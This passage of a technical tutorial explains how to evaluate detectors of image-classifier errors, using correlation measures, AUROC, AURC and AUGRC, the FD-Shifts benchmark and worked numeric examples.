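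The gap comes from the ties in the error column. The numerator of Spearman's correlation is 27.5, found by multiplying each input's two rank deviations from the average rank of 5.5 and adding the products. The denominator is $\sqrt{82.5 \times 52.5}$, where 82.5 is the sum of squared deviations for the scores and 52.5 is the sum for the labels, which is smaller because the labels are heavily tied. Walz, Eberl and Gneiting (2025), in *Assessing Monotone Dependence*, divide by the labels' sum alone, which gives 27.5/52.5 = 0.52. They show that for any zero-or-one outcome this version equals 2 × AUROC − 1 regardless of the class balance.

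On a large test set without tied scores, Spearman's correlation with the binary error label equals the rank-biserial correlation multiplied by $\sqrt{3p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the error rate. It therefore gives the same information as AUROC, plus a dependence on the error rate. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) accordingly uses Spearman's correlation to compare two continuous quantities and AUROC when the outcome is binary.

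It is also worth checking how ties were handled in a published Spearman value. *Connecting population-level AUC and latent scale-invariant $R^2$ via Semiparametric Gaussian Copula* (Dey and Zipunnikov, 2019) uses a Spearman formula without the usual tie correction as a step towards AUROC. For a random score and an error rate of one half, that formula gives 1.5, but an ordinary correlation cannot exceed 1.

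### The error rate and the scale of the scores

Suppose the three errors had scored 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80. The ordering would be perfect, with an AUROC of 1, but $r$ would be only 0.79, because $r$ measures linear fit and the scores still vary within each group. It can reach 1 only if all the errors share one score and all the correct predictions share another. McGrath and Meyer cite a ceiling of about 0.79 on $r$ for normally distributed scores. That ceiling applies when the two outcomes are equally common, and its match with the value for these ten inputs is a coincidence.

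The table shows what happens to each measure when the ten inputs change in various ways.

| Change to the ten inputs | AUROC | $r$ | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Errors moved to the three highest scores | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Ten copies of each correct prediction | 0.76 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Each score $s$ replaced by $s/(1-s)$ | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Six highest scores pushed close to 1, the rest close to 0, in the same order | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.42 |

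Making ten copies of each correct prediction lowers the error rate from 30% to 4% and cuts $r$ by more than half, even though the detector is no worse at telling errors from correct predictions. AUROC stays the same because each error still scores higher than the same share of correct predictions. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) explains that adding negatives (here, correct predictions) can change the mean rank of the positives (errors), but AUROC rescales this mean rank to remove the effect of class balance.

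The last two rows transform the scores without changing the order of the inputs. AUROC and Spearman's correlation stay the same because they depend only on that order. But $r$ rises to 0.47 when the transformation stretches the top of the scale, where an error has the highest score. It drops to 0.09 when the transformation nearly removes the differences among the six highest scores, which belong to two errors and four correct predictions. The value of $r$ for a distance will therefore differ from its value for the squared distance, even though the two scores flag the same inputs at matching thresholds.

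McGrath and Meyer trace the effect of the error rate with the standardized mean difference $d$, the gap between the two group means divided by the standard deviation within the groups. They use the conversion

$$r = \frac{d}{\sqrt{d^2 + \frac{1}{p(1-p)}}}.$$

With $d$ fixed at 0.80, $r$ falls from 0.37 when the two groups are equal in size to 0.33 when one holds a quarter of the cases and 0.11 when it holds 2%. AUROC is 0.71 for all three splits if the scores in both groups are normally distributed with equal variance.

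This matters in practice because good classifiers make few errors. A classifier that is 98.76% accurate on 10,000 test images makes 124 errors. Even a detector that ranked all 124 above every correct prediction would have a Spearman correlation of only 0.19 with the error label. Its $r$ could reach about 0.29 if the scores were normally distributed. On this test set, a Spearman correlation of 0.15 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.89, although it looks like a failure out of context.

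When two detectors score the same classifier on the same images, the error rate is the same for both, so only the shape of the scores can make $r$ and AUROC disagree. AUROC is the better choice if users will set a threshold or send the most suspect inputs to a person, because those uses depend only on order. The value of $r$ is useful if a later calculation will treat the score as a linear estimate of risk.

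McGrath and Meyer think neither kind of measure is better in general. A measure that depends on the base rate reflects how hard it is to predict a rare event, which may be what a user wants to know. But its value carries over to a deployed system only if errors are as common there as in the test set. A benchmark in which half the test images come from new classes doesn't meet that condition.

AUROC is independent of the error rate only when the scores for right predictions and the scores for wrong predictions each keep the same distribution. A less accurate classifier usually makes different errors, which may be harder to detect. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's image experiments, MSP's AUROC fell as the classifiers' error rates rose, from 97% on handwritten digits, where the error rate was 1.69%, to 87% on CIFAR-100. *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*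 (2020) warns against directly comparing such AUROCs between classifiers.

Some papers instead report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), with errors as the positive class. Precision depends heavily on how common errors are. Hendrycks and Gimpel's AUPR rose from 43% on CIFAR-10 to 62% on CIFAR-100, even though AUROC fell, because errors were more common on CIFAR-100, where a random score would get an AUPR of 21%, compared with 5% on CIFAR-10. *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (2019) notes that when comparing models, AUPR can therefore be higher either because the detector is better or because the classifier is worse.

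### An observed error and the probability of an error

The error label records what happened once. Kotelevskii and Panov (2024), in *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification via Risk Decompositions for Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, define a quantity behind it, the pointwise risk, which is the expected loss of a classifier at one particular input. If the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, the pointwise risk is the probability of an error at that input:

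$$R(x) = 1 - \eta_{\hat y(x)}(x),$$

where $\hat y(x)$ is the predicted class and $\eta_i(x)$ is the true probability that an input looking like $x$ belongs to class $i$.

If a photograph is so blurred that 70% of identical-looking photographs show a dog and 30% show a cat, a classifier that answers "dog" has a pointwise risk of 0.3. But the test set contains the photograph once, with one label, so the observed error is either 0 or 1. A classifier that answers "cat" has a risk of 0.7. Kotelevskii and Panov split this 0.7 into a Bayes risk of 0.3, which no classifier can avoid, and an excess risk of 0.4 from choosing the worse answer.

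Output scores and feature scores relate differently to this split. If a classifier's probabilities were the true ones, one minus MSP would equal the pointwise risk. A distance to the training data has no such connection with the Bayes risk, since the training set may contain many blurred photographs that could be either animal. A new blurred photograph would then lie close to those and get a low score despite a 30% chance of error. Kotelevskii and Panov remark that distances in a network's hidden space capture even the excess risk only partly.

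Even a detector whose score exactly equaled the pointwise risk could have an AUROC well below 1. If half the inputs have a risk of 0.1 and the other half 0.5, the detector's AUROC is 0.74 and its $r$ is 0.44.

In many photographs the true class is not in doubt. If a trained network always gives the same answer for such a photograph, that answer is either right or wrong, so the pointwise risk is 0 or 1. But many different photographs can get a score near 0.40, and the network may be right about some and wrong about others. The useful quantity for judging a detector is therefore the probability of an error among inputs with about the same score. The single error at 0.40 in the ten-input example is almost no evidence about that probability, because one error in one trial would be likely if the probability were 90% and unsurprising even if it were 30%.

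Kotelevskii and Panov point out that nobody can compute the pointwise risk directly, because the true class probabilities are unknown. They also assume that every input belongs to one of the known classes, which excludes inputs from new classes.

### Graded targets

A graded measure of how badly the classifier did on each input can replace the zero-or-one error label. The usual choices are the probability $p_y$ that the classifier gave to the true class $y$, and the cross-entropy loss, $-\ln p_y$. For the dog photograph from earlier, the classifier gave probabilities of 0.844 to dog, 0.114 to cat and 0.042 to horse. The loss is 0.17 if the animal is a dog, 2.17 if it is a cat and 3.17 if it is a horse.

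Unlike a binary error label, a graded target separates near misses from confident mistakes, and secure correct predictions from lucky ones. Because it also varies within the errors and within the correct predictions, a detector score's correlation with it may be more stable when errors are rare.

But the extra detail comes only from the classifier's probabilities, and the loss still depends on the same single label. For the blurred photograph, the loss is 0.17 or 2.17 depending on which animal was in front of the camera. Grading the error does not reduce this noise, but collecting several people's labels for each image would.

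Graded targets can also assign a lower loss to a wrong prediction than to a right one. If a classifier gives its three classes probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 and the first is true, the prediction is right and the log loss is 0.92. If it gives 0.55 and 0.45 to two classes and nothing to the third, and the second is true, the prediction is wrong but the loss is only 0.80. A detector that ranked these inputs by loss would rank the correct prediction as more suspect.

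A more serious distortion favours detectors that use the classifier's probabilities. When a prediction is correct, the true class is the top class, so the loss equals minus the logarithm of MSP. One minus MSP therefore ranks correct predictions perfectly by loss, however well or badly it finds errors. Correct predictions would make up 95% of the test images for Hendrycks and Gimpel's CIFAR-10 classifier. A feature distance has no such advantage, so comparing the two scores against the loss partly tests whether a score is a function of MSP.

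*DEUP* (2021) trains a small network to predict another model's errors. It evaluates uncertainty estimates on out-of-distribution data against a graded target, the true generalization error, and reports their Spearman correlation with it alongside the usual OOD-detection AUROC. With CIFAR-10 classifiers tested on the house numbers of SVHN, a variance estimate from an earlier method had a correlation of about 0.38 and a data density estimate about 0.31. Feeding both into the error predictor worked better than using them directly.

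A CIFAR-10 classifier has no classes for house numbers, however, so all its predictions on SVHN are wrong. The error label is 1 for every input, and $r$ and AUROC are undefined when the label is constant. The graded error still varies, so a score can be correlated with it. That correlation is evidence of how well the score tracks the size of the loss on unfamiliar inputs, not of how well it separates right predictions from wrong ones.

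The objections mostly disappear when the task has a graded error. *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (2026) concerns models that predict a number, where the squared difference from the true value is the natural measure of error. It uses Spearman's correlation between predicted variance and squared error because rescaling the uncertainties afterwards does not change it. For a classifier whose wrong answers are all about equally bad, the error label is the safer main target.

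### How many errors a comparison needs

AUROC from a test set is an estimate, and its precision depends mostly on the number of errors. Walz and colleagues give the classical large-sample result, which in terms of the number of errors $n_1$ and correct predictions $n_0$ is

$$\text{SE} \approx \sqrt{\frac{v_1}{n_1} + \frac{v_0}{n_0}}.$$

$v_1$ is the variance, across errors, of the share of correct predictions that score below each error. In the ten-input example the shares are 1, 6/7 and 3/7, and their variance is 0.059. $v_0$ is the variance, across correct predictions, of the share of errors that score above each correct prediction, which is 0.054 here. The standard error is then 0.17, and the usual 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either way, runs from 0.44 to 1.09, although AUROC can't exceed 1. Because the interval includes 0.5, the AUROC expected by chance, ten inputs can't establish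 that this detector is any better than chance.

If the same two variances held for the 10,000 images with 124 errors, the standard error would be 0.022 and the interval would run from about 0.72 to 0.80. Almost 99% of the squared standard error comes from the 124 errors, so adding thousands of images that the classifier gets right would hardly narrow the interval. Halving its width would take about four times as many errors, or about 40,000 images at this accuracy.

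A bootstrap gives an interval without a formula and works for $r$, Spearman's correlation and AUROC. The researcher draws 10,000 inputs at random from the test set with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all, and keeps each score together with its error label. They compute the statistic on the drawn inputs and repeat this a few thousand times. The interval is the middle 95% of the results. The method fails on very small test sets because a draw may contain no errors, which leaves AUROC undefined. This would happen in about 3% of draws from the ten inputs.

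The number of errors should be free to vary from one draw to the next, because it would also vary from one test set to another. This matters especially for $r$, which depends on the error rate. *Point-biserial correlation* (Bonett, 2019) defines the coefficient separately for designs with fixed and random group sizes, and derives standard errors and confidence intervals for it. In error detection the group sizes are random, since nobody decides in advance how many predictions will be wrong.

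Comparing two detectors calls for a paired calculation, in which the researcher computes both AUROCs from the same inputs on each draw and records the difference. Both detectors tend to do well on a draw that happens to contain easy errors, and the subtraction removes much of this shared variation. Suppose two detectors score 0.76 and 0.80, each with a standard error of 0.022, and their results across draws have a correlation of 0.8. The difference of 0.04 has a standard error of 0.014, compared with 0.031 if the detectors were scored on two separate test sets. Its interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.07, which excludes zero even though the detectors' separate intervals overlap.

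Walz and colleagues offer a test of this kind that needs no resampling. It extends DeLong and colleagues' standard test for comparing two AUROCs to cover rank correlations with graded outcomes as well. A researcher could therefore use the same procedure for both the error label and the loss.

Both methods assume that the inputs are independent. If a test set includes each photograph at four levels of brightness, it has only one independent photograph for every four images, so the bootstrap should draw each photograph together with all its versions. None of these intervals covers the effect of retraining, which changes the error labels, so a claim about a detector in general needs several trained classifiers, with enough errors on each.

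### Plotting the error rate by score

A single coefficient can't show where in the score range the errors are. To see that, we can sort the inputs by score, divide them into bins with equal numbers of inputs, and plot each bin's error rate against its average score. Equal-width bins are an alternative, but most scores tend to fall into a few of them, leaving the others nearly empty. The ten inputs are enough for only two bins. The five highest-scoring inputs have an error rate of 40%, and the five lowest-scoring have an error rate of 20%.

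If a score tracks error, the points rise from left to right. Where they are flat, differences in score carry no information about error. Errors in the leftmost bins matter especially because a detector will accept those inputs at almost any threshold. Two detectors with the same AUROC can differ in these bins if one gives a few errors its lowest scores and the other misranks inputs in the middle of the range. Unlike a calibration plot, this plot doesn't require the score to be a probability.

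Each point needs an error bar. If the 10,000 images are split into ten bins of 1,000, a bin with 12 errors has an observed error rate of 1.2%, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7% to 2.1%. A bin with no errors could still have a true rate of up to about 0.3%. Small dips in the curve are therefore usually noise, and fewer, larger bins are often better for an accurate classifier.

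Şimşek, Hall and Sagun (2022), in *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples*, made plots of this kind for CIFAR-10 and three later datasets with the same ten classes. Their "confusion score" measures how much a group of networks disagrees about an image. To compute it, they averaged the networks' class probabilities at each stage of training, took the entropy of that average, and then averaged the entropy over all stages. The score needs no labels, but it does need several networks and a record of their training, so it is more a measure of an image's difficulty than a ready-made detector.

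For ResNet-18 networks, the error rate was low among images with low confusion scores and rose with the score. In the low-score bins, it was nearly the same on all four datasets. Most of the extra errors on the three shifted datasets came from the high-score bins, where those datasets also had more images. The average confusion score was 0.36 on the CIFAR-10 test images, where the networks were 83% accurate, and 0.64 on CINIC-10, the hardest set, where they were 57% accurate.

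The same score tracked errors less well for other classifiers. Simple feedforward networks, which lack ResNets' built-in assumptions about images, had errors spread more evenly across the bins. A score can therefore track one architecture's errors better than another's, even on the same images.

Şimşek and colleagues also looked at the errors with the lowest confusion scores, where the networks had agreed on an answer that was marked wrong. Some were dataset mistakes, such as cars labelled "truck", where a correct prediction was counted as an error. In others the networks had relied on a misleading cue, mistaking planes over the sea for ships and dogs with pointed ears for cats. A score based on disagreement cannot flag these errors, because all the networks learned the same shortcut from the same training images. When a test set yields only 124 errors, a few dozen wrong labels among the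 low scores could noticeably lower a good detector's AUROC, so it is worth checking those images before concluding that the detector is poor.

In *Prediction Confidence from Neighbors*, Philipsen and Moeslund (2020) trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it, on three-dimensional point clouds for work on automating slaughterhouses. For each new sample, they plotted the error in the rebuilt cloud against the distance from the sample's compressed features to those of the nearest training sample. The error tended to grow with distance, and they concluded that they could use a distance threshold to decide which predictions to trust.

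The paper reports the trend without a coefficient or an interval, so its strength is hard to judge. The trend also concerns reconstruction error rather than classification error. An autoencoder has to rebuild its entire input from the features, so any unfamiliar detail can make the result worse. A classifier only has to pick the right class, which it can do even for a dog in a very unusual photograph. The plot is good evidence that distance tracks reconstruction error, but testing the same claim for a classifier requires plotting that classifier's wrong predictions against distance.

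## Scoring the detector and the classifier together

Error-detection AUROC gives a fair comparison only between detectors that monitor the same classifier, because a method that changes the classifier also changes which errors there are to find. Monte Carlo dropout, for example, averages the network's outputs over many runs, each with a random selection of units switched off, and the averaged prediction sometimes differs from the original. Other methods change the classifier by training it with a modified loss.

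The classifier got three of the ten inputs in the previous section wrong, and the detector's AUROC was 0.76. Suppose a new training method leaves all ten detector scores unchanged, but the classifier now also gets the inputs scored 0.90 and 0.70 wrong. Accuracy falls from 70% to 50%, but AUROC rises to 0.92 because four of the five errors now score higher than every correct prediction. A researcher who compared the two methods by AUROC would choose the one with the less accurate classifier.

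Jaeger and colleagues illustrate the problem with three hypothetical methods that produce identical confidence scores. One lowers the classifier's accuracy, another changes which predictions are wrong but not how many, and the last leaves the classifier unchanged. The method that lowers accuracy gets the best AUROC. Reporting accuracy alongside AUROC would reveal this, but readers would still have to decide how much accuracy to give up for a better AUROC. Jaeger and colleagues therefore recommend a single measure that depends on both, the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which earlier researchers had proposed for selective classification.

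### The risk-coverage curve

Suppose a system accepts every prediction whose detector score is below a threshold $\lambda$ and rejects the rest. Coverage is the share of inputs it accepts. Selective risk is the error rate among those inputs,

$$R(\lambda) = \frac{\sum_i e_i\,\mathbb{1}[s_i < \lambda]}{\sum_i \mathbb{1}[s_i < \lambda]},$$

where $e_i$ is the error label of input $i$, $s_i$ is its score, and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) gives the matching definition for a whole population, which is the expected loss on accepted inputs divided by the probability of accepting an input.

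The curve for the ten inputs starts at the lowest threshold that accepts any of them, and the threshold then rises to accept one more input at a time. The input scored 0.10 is accepted first. The errors, scored 0.40, 0.80 and 0.95, are accepted fourth, eighth and tenth.

| Coverage | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the newest input | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
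| Errors accepted so far | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Selective risk | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.30 |

The curve jumps whenever the system accepts an error and falls as correct predictions reduce the share of errors among accepted inputs. At full coverage it always reaches the classifier's overall error rate, which is 0.30 here. AURC is the average height of the curve, and lower values are better. Here it is 0.153, the mean of the ten selective risks.

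Two reference values make an AURC easier to interpret. A detector with random scores has an expected selective risk equal to the error rate at every coverage, so its AURC would be 0.30 on average. A perfect detector would accept the three errors last and have an AURC of 0.065, which is above zero because the system has to accept some errors at high coverage. With the damaged classifier, which makes five errors, AURC rises from 0.153 to 0.222, correctly reflecting that the system has got worse.

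Published values of AURC also depend on how the researcher computes the area. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a paper on combining confidence with feature distance, uses the plain mean given here. Jaeger and colleagues join the points with straight lines, which gives 0.138 for the same ten inputs. The difference is tiny on a test set of thousands of images, but tied scores can cause larger ones. Jaeger and colleagues found that one public implementation treated tied inputs as if they had an order, so the result depended partly on chance. Another implementation let the risk drop to zero after the last point of the curve, which favoured detectors that gave many inputs the same top confidence. *ShiftGuard* avoids the first problem by averaging over all possible orders of the tied inputs.

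### Confident errors and generalized risk

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, argue that AURC gives far too much weight to errors with low detector scores, which are the errors the system is most confident about. Jaeger was the senior author, so the criticism comes partly from the team that had recommended AURC.

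The weight of each error is easy to work out. An error that comes in at place $t$ out of $n$ raises the selective risk by $1/t$ at that point, by $1/(t+1)$ at the next, and so on up to $1/n$. Its total contribution to AURC is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{1}{t} + \frac{1}{t+1} + \dots + \frac{1}{n}\right).$$

In the ten-input example, the error in fourth place contributes 0.110 to AURC, the one in eighth place 0.034 and the one in tenth place 0.010. Before rounding, these add up to the AURC of 0.153. An error in first place would contribute 0.293. Moving it from first to second would lower AURC by 0.1, while moving an error from ninth to tenth would lower it by only 0.011. AUROC would change by the same amount for both moves. On a test set of 10,000 images, an error in first place adds about 14 times as much to AURC as an error in the middle of the ranking.

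The cause is the denominator of selective risk. At low coverage the system has accepted few inputs, so a single error makes up a large share of them. Traub and colleagues argue that selective risk is the right quantity for a user who has already chosen a threshold and wants to know how far to trust an accepted prediction. They consider it the wrong quantity to average over thresholds, because it ignores how many inputs each threshold rejects. They replace it with generalized risk, which divides the accepted errors by all $n$ inputs:

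$$G(\lambda) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i e_i\,\mathbb{1}[s_i < \lambda].$$

Generalized risk equals coverage times selective risk. It is the chance that the classifier gets a random input wrong and the detector accepts it. For the ten inputs, it is 0 at the first three coverages, 0.1 at the next four, 0.2 at the next two and 0.3 at full coverage. The AUGRC is the area under the curve of generalized risk against coverage. With straight lines between the points, starting from zero at zero coverage, the area is 0.095.

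AUGRC has a simple formula in terms of accuracy and error-detection AUROC. Draw two inputs $x$ and $x'$ at random from the test set and use the score of $x'$ as the threshold. That score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so it produces all coverages equally often. AUGRC is therefore the probability that $x$ is wrong and scores lower than $x'$, with ties counting half. Writing $a$ for accuracy, there are two cases:

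- Both inputs are wrong, with probability $(1-a)^2$. Neither is more likely than the other to have the lower score, so this case contributes $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$.
- Only $x$ is wrong, with probability $a(1-a)$. An error scores lower than a correct prediction with probability $1 - \text{AUROC}$, so this case contributes $(1-\text{AUROC})\,a(1-a)$.

Adding them gives Traub and colleagues' result:

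$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\,a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2.$$

For the ten inputs, accuracy is 0.7 and AUROC is 16/21, so the terms are 5/21 × 0.21 = 0.050 and 0.09/2 = 0.045. Their sum is 0.095, the same as the area. A perfect detector would still score 0.045, because that term depends only on the classifier. A random detector would score 0.15, half the error rate.

The formula shows that AUGRC always improves when either accuracy or AUROC rises and the other stays the same. AURC does not always improve in these cases. The table gives two more sets of errors for the ten inputs, with places counted from the least suspect input.

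| System | Places of the errors | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4, 8, 10 | 70% | 0.76 | 0.153 | 0.095 |
| Damaged classifier | 4, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 50% | 0.92 | 0.222 | 0.145 |
| One very confident error | 1, 9, 10 | 70% | 0.67 | 0.324 | 0.115 |
| Four moderate errors | 4, 6, 7, 8 | 60% | 0.63 | 0.256 | 0.170 |

The system with four moderate errors has lower accuracy and lower AUROC than the system with one very confident error, yet its AURC is better. Traub and colleagues give a similar example with twenty predictions.

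AURC's preference makes sense for a user who accepts only the three least suspect predictions, because that user would see none of the four moderate errors. Above 50% coverage, the system with one very confident error always has the lower selective risk. The better choice therefore depends on how many predictions the user intends to keep. Traub and colleagues suggest that where an application rules out some coverages, researchers could measure the area over only the remaining range.

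At low coverage, the risk-coverage curve on a real test set depends on a handful of images, and some of those may have wrong labels. On CIFAR-10, Traub and colleagues compared DeepGamblers, which trains the classifier with an option to abstain and uses the resulting "reservation" as a score, with the entropy of Monte Carlo dropout's averaged prediction. DeepGamblers had both the higher accuracy and the higher AUROC, but dropout had the better AURC. Four of DeepGamblers' 446 errors caused the first four peaks of its curve, at coverages up to about 27%. For both methods, the images behind the most confident errors were ambiguous or mislabelled, so part of the AURC penalty came from flaws in the dataset.

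When two detectors monitor the same classifier on the same images, AUGRC ranks them exactly as AUROC does. It adds information only when the classifiers differ, and its formula then determines how accuracy trades off against AUROC. For a classifier with 75.5% accuracy and an AUROC of 87.5%, one more point of accuracy improves AUGRC as much as about 1.7 more points of AUROC. For one with 98.76% accuracy and an AUROC of 94.9%, the equivalent is about 5 points of AUROC. These rates follow from counting accepted errors evenly over all coverages. They don't take into account how harmful an error or a rejection is in a particular application.

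Researchers also need to state how they compute AUGRC. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) joins the points with straight lines, as here, and warns that using a plain mean over the coverages instead can change a comparison. The plain mean adds the error rate divided by $2n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs. For the ten inputs, this would raise AUGRC from 0.095 to 0.110. For 10,000 images and an error rate of 5%, it would add only 0.0000025.

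### The FD-Shifts benchmark

Jaeger and colleagues built FD-Shifts in 2022 to compare methods from the separate research fields on the same tests. They made three changes to correct what they saw as pitfalls in earlier evaluations. They replaced metrics that excluded some methods or ignored a method's effect on the classifier with AURC. They also tested methods under many kinds of shift instead of on a single source of error, and used the error label instead of the outlier label as the target.

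The benchmark has six sets of training data:

- CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, the small images used throughout the field.
- iWildCam, which consists of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras.
- CAMELYON-17, which consists of microscope images of tissue.
- BREEDS-Entity-13, which groups ImageNet photographs into thirteen broad classes.

Jaeger and colleagues tested every classifier on unshifted test images from its own dataset. Of their four tests of sub-class shift, three use new settings or varieties in iWildCam, CAMELYON-17 and BREEDS. For the fourth, they trained a classifier on the broad categories of CIFAR-100, such as fish or people, and held out one kind from each category for the test. To test corruption, they damaged the CIFAR images in 15 ways, each at five intensities.

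To test new-class shift, Jaeger and colleagues train a classifier on one of SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and take new classes from the other two and Tiny ImageNet. In further tests, they hold out a random 40% of the classes of SVHN or iWildCam during training. They count the held-out classes as near-OOD, as well as each CIFAR set when the classifier was trained on the other. They count everything else as far-OOD, including Tiny ImageNet, which Zhang and colleagues' benchmark treats as near-OOD for CIFAR.

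The scores include MSP, entropy and max-logit, each with and without Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network 50 times on every image. Two more dropout scores measure the average entropy of these runs and the disagreement between them. DeepGamblers, ConfidNet and an earlier method by DeVries and Taylor need extra training. In DeVries and Taylor's method, the network learns to output its own confidence. ConfidNet adds a small network to a trained classifier, and this small network learns to predict the probability the classifier gives to the true class.

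The Mahalanobis score is the only feature distance in the benchmark. Jaeger and colleagues tested it only on a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and relates them to one another, because its best published results came from transformers pretrained on ImageNet. They tested all the other scores on older convolutional networks, and most of them on the transformer too. Results are averages over five training runs for most datasets, ten for CAMELYON-17 and two for BREEDS.

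### Where the Mahalanobis score wins and loses

No method from the literature beat the softmax baselines across all the tests. At least one of the two MSP baselines, single-pass or averaged over dropout passes, was best or close to best on every unshifted test set and under every shift except new classes, but either can do badly alone. On CAMELYON-17 under sub-class shift, the transformer's AURC × 1000 was 62.5 with single-pass MSP and 304 with the dropout version, mostly because dropout reduced its accuracy from 83.4% to 60.5%.

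The table compares MSP and the Mahalanobis score on the transformer. AURC is multiplied by 1,000, and the other columns are percentages. In the rows with new classes, every new-class image counts as an error in the accuracy column.

| Training data and test | Accuracy | AURC, MSP | AURC, Mahalanobis | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, no shift | 91.6 | 14.2 | 21.4 | 90.3 | 83.0 |
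| CIFAR-100, sub-class shift | 79.9 | 70.0 | 158 | 81.8 | 57.6 |
| CIFAR-100, corruption | 77.0 | 69.0 | 83.4 | 87.3 | 81.8 |
| BREEDS, sub-class shift | 75.9 | 105 | 159 | 78.2 | 63.4 |
| CIFAR-100, new classes from CIFAR-10 | 45.2 | 238 | 219 | 91.9 | 94.3 |
| iWildCam, held-back species | 49.1 | 267 | 360 | 86.1 | 71.3 |
| SVHN, new classes from CIFAR-10 | 71.0 | 52.7 | 48.8 | 98.1 | 99.3 |

On CIFAR-100 under sub-class shift, the classifier's error rate is 20.1%, so a random detector would have an AURC of about 201. The Mahalanobis score's AURC is 158, which is closer to the random detector's than to MSP's 70.0. Its AUROC of 57.6% confirms that it hardly separated right predictions from wrong ones. An unfamiliar kind of fish may well lie far from the training features, but that distance was evidently a poor predictor of whether the classifier would still call it a fish.

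On SVHN with CIFAR-10 images as new classes, the Mahalanobis score gets 48.8 and MSP gets 52.7. A perfect detector would get about 47, so Mahalanobis is only about 2 points from the limit, while MSP is about 6. Every CIFAR-10 image here is both unfamiliar and misclassified, so a score that finds unfamiliar images also finds errors.

Jaeger and colleagues ran nine scores on the transformer, and Mahalanobis came last on five of the six unshifted test sets and three of the four tests of sub-class shift. They conclude that OOD-detection methods have an advantage only on far-OOD classes, with SVHN's held-back classes as the one exception. Mahalanobis did somewhat better in their table than this conclusion suggests. It also came first on both tests where one CIFAR set supplied new classes for the other, though it came last on iWildCam's held-back species.

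Some of these leads may disappear when the classifier is retrained. When Jaeger and colleagues checked their Mahalanobis implementation against published results, its AUROC for a CIFAR-100 classifier with CIFAR-10 as new classes had a standard deviation of 7.9 points over five runs. Its average lead over MSP in that check was 2.1 points.

Differences in AURC between classifiers reflect the classifiers more than the detectors. On unshifted CIFAR-100 images, MSP's AURC × 1000 was 70.2 for the convolutional network and 14.2 for the transformer. The transformer's accuracy was much higher (91.6% versus 75.1%), but its AUROC was only slightly higher (90.3% versus 87.4%). The AUGRC formula can separate the effects of accuracy and AUROC. The convolutional network has an AUGRC × 1000 of about 55. Changing only its AUROC to match the transformer's would lower this to 49, while changing only its accuracy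 would lower it to 13. For this reason, Jaeger and colleagues kept the architecture and most of the training procedure the same for all the scores they compared.

### ConfidNet against Monte Carlo dropout

In the paper that introduced it, ConfidNet had a higher AUROC than Monte Carlo dropout on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Jaeger and colleagues reproduced this result with a convolutional network, but found that dropout also made the classifier more accurate. The table adds AUGRC values from Traub and colleagues. Both areas are multiplied by 1,000, and "dropout" means MSP averaged over the dropout passes.

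| Dataset and method | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ConfidNet | 94.3% | 94.2% | 5.32 | 4.70 |
| CIFAR-10, dropout | 94.5% | 94.1% | 5.23 | 4.56 |
| CIFAR-100, ConfidNet | 73.3% | 88.9% | 72.7 | 57.5 |
| CIFAR-100, dropout | 75.5% | 87.5% | 67.0 | 53.1 |

ConfidNet is better at finding its classifier's errors, but the system with dropout lets fewer errors through on average because its classifier makes fewer. On CIFAR-100, the dropout system's accuracy is 2.2 points higher, which at the exchange rate of 1.7 equals about 3.7 points of AUROC, while ConfidNet's AUROC is only 1.4 points higher. The CIFAR-10 figures are too close to support a firm conclusion without confidence intervals.

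The more accurate classifier doesn't always get the better joint score. On CAMELYON-17, dropout was more accurate than ConfidNet (95.2% against 94.0%), but ConfidNet had the higher AUROC (95.6% against 90.6%) and the better (lower) AURC (5.04 against 6.93).

### A rounding error in the softmax

Jaeger and colleagues found that the numerical precision of the softmax can determine how MSP ranks against other scores. When they stored the logits as 16-bit numbers to save disk space, MSP's results became much worse, and returning to the usual 32 bits did not fully restore them.

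In 32-bit arithmetic, the largest number below 1 is about 0.99999994, so the top probability rounds to exactly 1 if all the other classes together have a probability below about 0.00000003. This happens when the top logit exceeds the rest by roughly 17. Two predictions with leads of 20 and 30 therefore get the same MSP, and the detector can't rank one as safer than the other.

Because the transformer is so confident, rounding affected 81.8% of its predictions on CIFAR-10 at 32 bits and 1.9% at 64 bits. Its accuracy on that dataset was 98.76%.

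| Precision of the softmax | AUROC of MSP | AURC × 1000 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 69.30% | 7.614 |
| 32-bit | 85.85% | 3.480 |
| 64-bit | 94.90% | 0.950 |

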